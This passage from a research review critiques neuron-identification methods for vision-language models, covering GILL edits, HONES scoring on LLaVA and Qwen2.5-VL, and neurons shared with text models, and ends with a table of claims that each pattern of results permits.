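To test the picture neurons, the researchers changed their output weights so that GILL drew a cat instead of a dog, and measured the size of the change needed. The change was 0.255 with their method, 0.259 with neurons chosen by activation alone, and 0.601 with neurons chosen by causal effect. The advantage over activation alone is tiny. A small edit doesn't show that the neurons represent dogs, since the edit is designed to move the final vector towards the one for a cat.

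### HONES

HONES scores each neuron by how its contribution changes when the model loses information from certain attention heads. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) developed it on LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *From Heads to Neurons*. To choose these heads, they replace each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measure how much the model's performance drops. They keep the 30 most important heads in LLaVA and the 25 most important in Qwen for the next step.

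That step uses each neuron's activation at the last input token. With $u_y$ for a direction built from the unembedding vectors of all the tokens in the correct answer, the neuron's contribution $c_i$ and its final score $I_i$ are

$$c_i = a_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_y), \qquad I_i=\sum_h w_h\,\operatorname{mean}\big[\max(0,\;c_i-c_i^{(h)})\big]$$

Here $c_i^{(h)}$ is the contribution after replacing head $h$, and $w_h$ is that head's share of the total importance. If replacing a head lowers a neuron's contribution from 3 to 1, the neuron scores 2 for that head, while a neuron whose contribution stays at 4 scores 0. The method needs no gradients, and on LLaVA it took 8.3 seconds per example, compared with 46.5 for a gradient-based method.

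HONES still depends on the vocabulary. Adding the vectors for "fire" and "hydrant" also loses their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum. Replacing a head can't affect the layers before it, so HONES doesn't credit a neuron for supplying that head with information. It can therefore easily miss early detectors at the visual tokens.

The tests used 12,000 COCO photographs and four tasks: answering questions, reading text in the image, writing captions, and matching captions to images. The researchers chose neurons on 7,000 photographs and tested them on 3,000 others. This table gives the relative drop in performance, in percent, after removing 1% of all neurons:

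| Model | Neurons removed | Questions | Reading | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | HONES | 27.3 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Highest average activation | 6.8 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Random | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HONES | 36.5 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Random | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

This result depends on which heads are chosen. When the researchers chose heads at random, the drop for questions in LLaVA was only 9.7%. They did not match the random neurons for activation, but the comparison with highly active neurons partly makes up for that.

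Some groups were also specific to one task. Removing the neurons selected only for reading lowered LLaVA's reading score by 6.5% and slightly improved its scores on the other three tasks. The researchers measured effects on whole tasks and didn't test whether any of the neurons matter for a particular object.

Neurons shared by questions, reading and captions had the largest effect on LLaVA's captions, a drop of 14.3%. When the researchers covered the written words in the photographs, the drop shrank to 4.4%, so much of the effect came from that text. The same control would be useful in a hydrant study, because lettering on a hydrant could cause the same confusion.

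The researchers repeated the analysis on other datasets and report similar results. But the largest drops they list for those datasets, 36.50, 21.00, 24.80 and 5.35, are identical to Qwen's in the main test. This looks like a copying error, so I would not count these results as independent confirmation.

To steer the model, Wang, Hu and Jiang learned one multiplier for each neuron in a selected group, using 2,000 further photographs with correct answers. LLaVA's question-answering accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.3%, compared with 65.3% when they trained multipliers for random neurons. The selected neurons are evidently a good place to adjust the model, but because the multipliers were trained on correct answers, the gain is weak evidence about what the neurons did before they were adjusted.

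### Neurons shared with text models

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared multimodal models with text models on mathematics problems. They use "neuron" for a row or column of a weight matrix, and most of those they found are in attention blocks. They selected the neurons whose removal changed a layer's output the most. Across the pairs of models, 48.0% to 74.5% of the neurons selected in either model were selected in both.

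Most pairs started from the same or closely related language models, so they may have inherited much of this overlap. Some of the shared units may also be important for any input. Comparing the selections on ordinary text would help separate these general units from units for mathematics.

In the amplification test, Cui and colleagues strengthened one shared unit at a time and counted the tokens the model then produced. One unit in Qwen2.5-Math was associated with "cube", "square" and "round". GPT-4o classified 80.4% of the units in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as related to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematics problems, which would produce such words anyway, and the score doesn't subtract how often the tokens appeared before amplification.

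Zeroing the shared units reduced three multimodal models to a score of 0 on every benchmark, while zeroing the same number of random units did much less damage. The benchmarks included multiple-choice science questions, some of which a model would get right by guessing, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers, much like LLaVA without its five critical neurons. This suggests that the shared units have a general role rather than a specific one, although the researchers conclude that they are "both necessary and specific" to inference.

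The transfer result is more encouraging. The researchers took the difference between the two models' weights, simplified it, and added part of it to the multimodal model, only at the shared units. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's solution score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, rose from 37.5 to 42.1. The average gain across five models was 2.0 points, but three changed by less than one point. The researchers compared several ways of merging the shared units but didn't try the same merge with random units, so the gain may not depend on which units they chose.

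### What each result permits a researcher to claim

The claims below assume that the test uses new photographs, compares the selected neurons with matched random ones, and finds a clearly larger effect for the selected neurons. "Removal" means replacing a neuron's activations with zero or an average.

| Pattern of results | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Activation tracks hydrants, but removal changes nothing | The neurons detect hydrants. They may be redundant or unused. |
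| Removal lowers "fire hydrant", but activation doesn't track hydrants | The neurons help to produce the phrase. They are not hydrant detectors. |
| Removing one neuron does nothing, but removing the group lowers the phrase | The group matters. The role of each neuron is unknown. |
| Amplification adds hydrants to captions, but removal changes nothing | The neurons can push the model towards hydrants. It may not normally rely on them. |
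| Removal lowers "fire hydrant" and "post box" equally, and general ability stays intact | The neurons have a broader role, such as naming street furniture. |
| Removal damages every task or garbles the text | The neurons are important in general. The test says nothing about hydrants. |
| Activation tracks hydrants, and removal at the visual tokens lowers only "fire hydrant" | The model uses the neurons to recognise hydrants in photographs. |
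| The same removal lowers the phrase, and copying the activations into a matched photograph without a hydrant raises it | The neurons also carry information that can make the model report a hydrant. |
| Activation tracks hydrants in photographs and text, and removal has a specific effect in both | They are multimodal hydrant neurons that affect the output in both modalities. |
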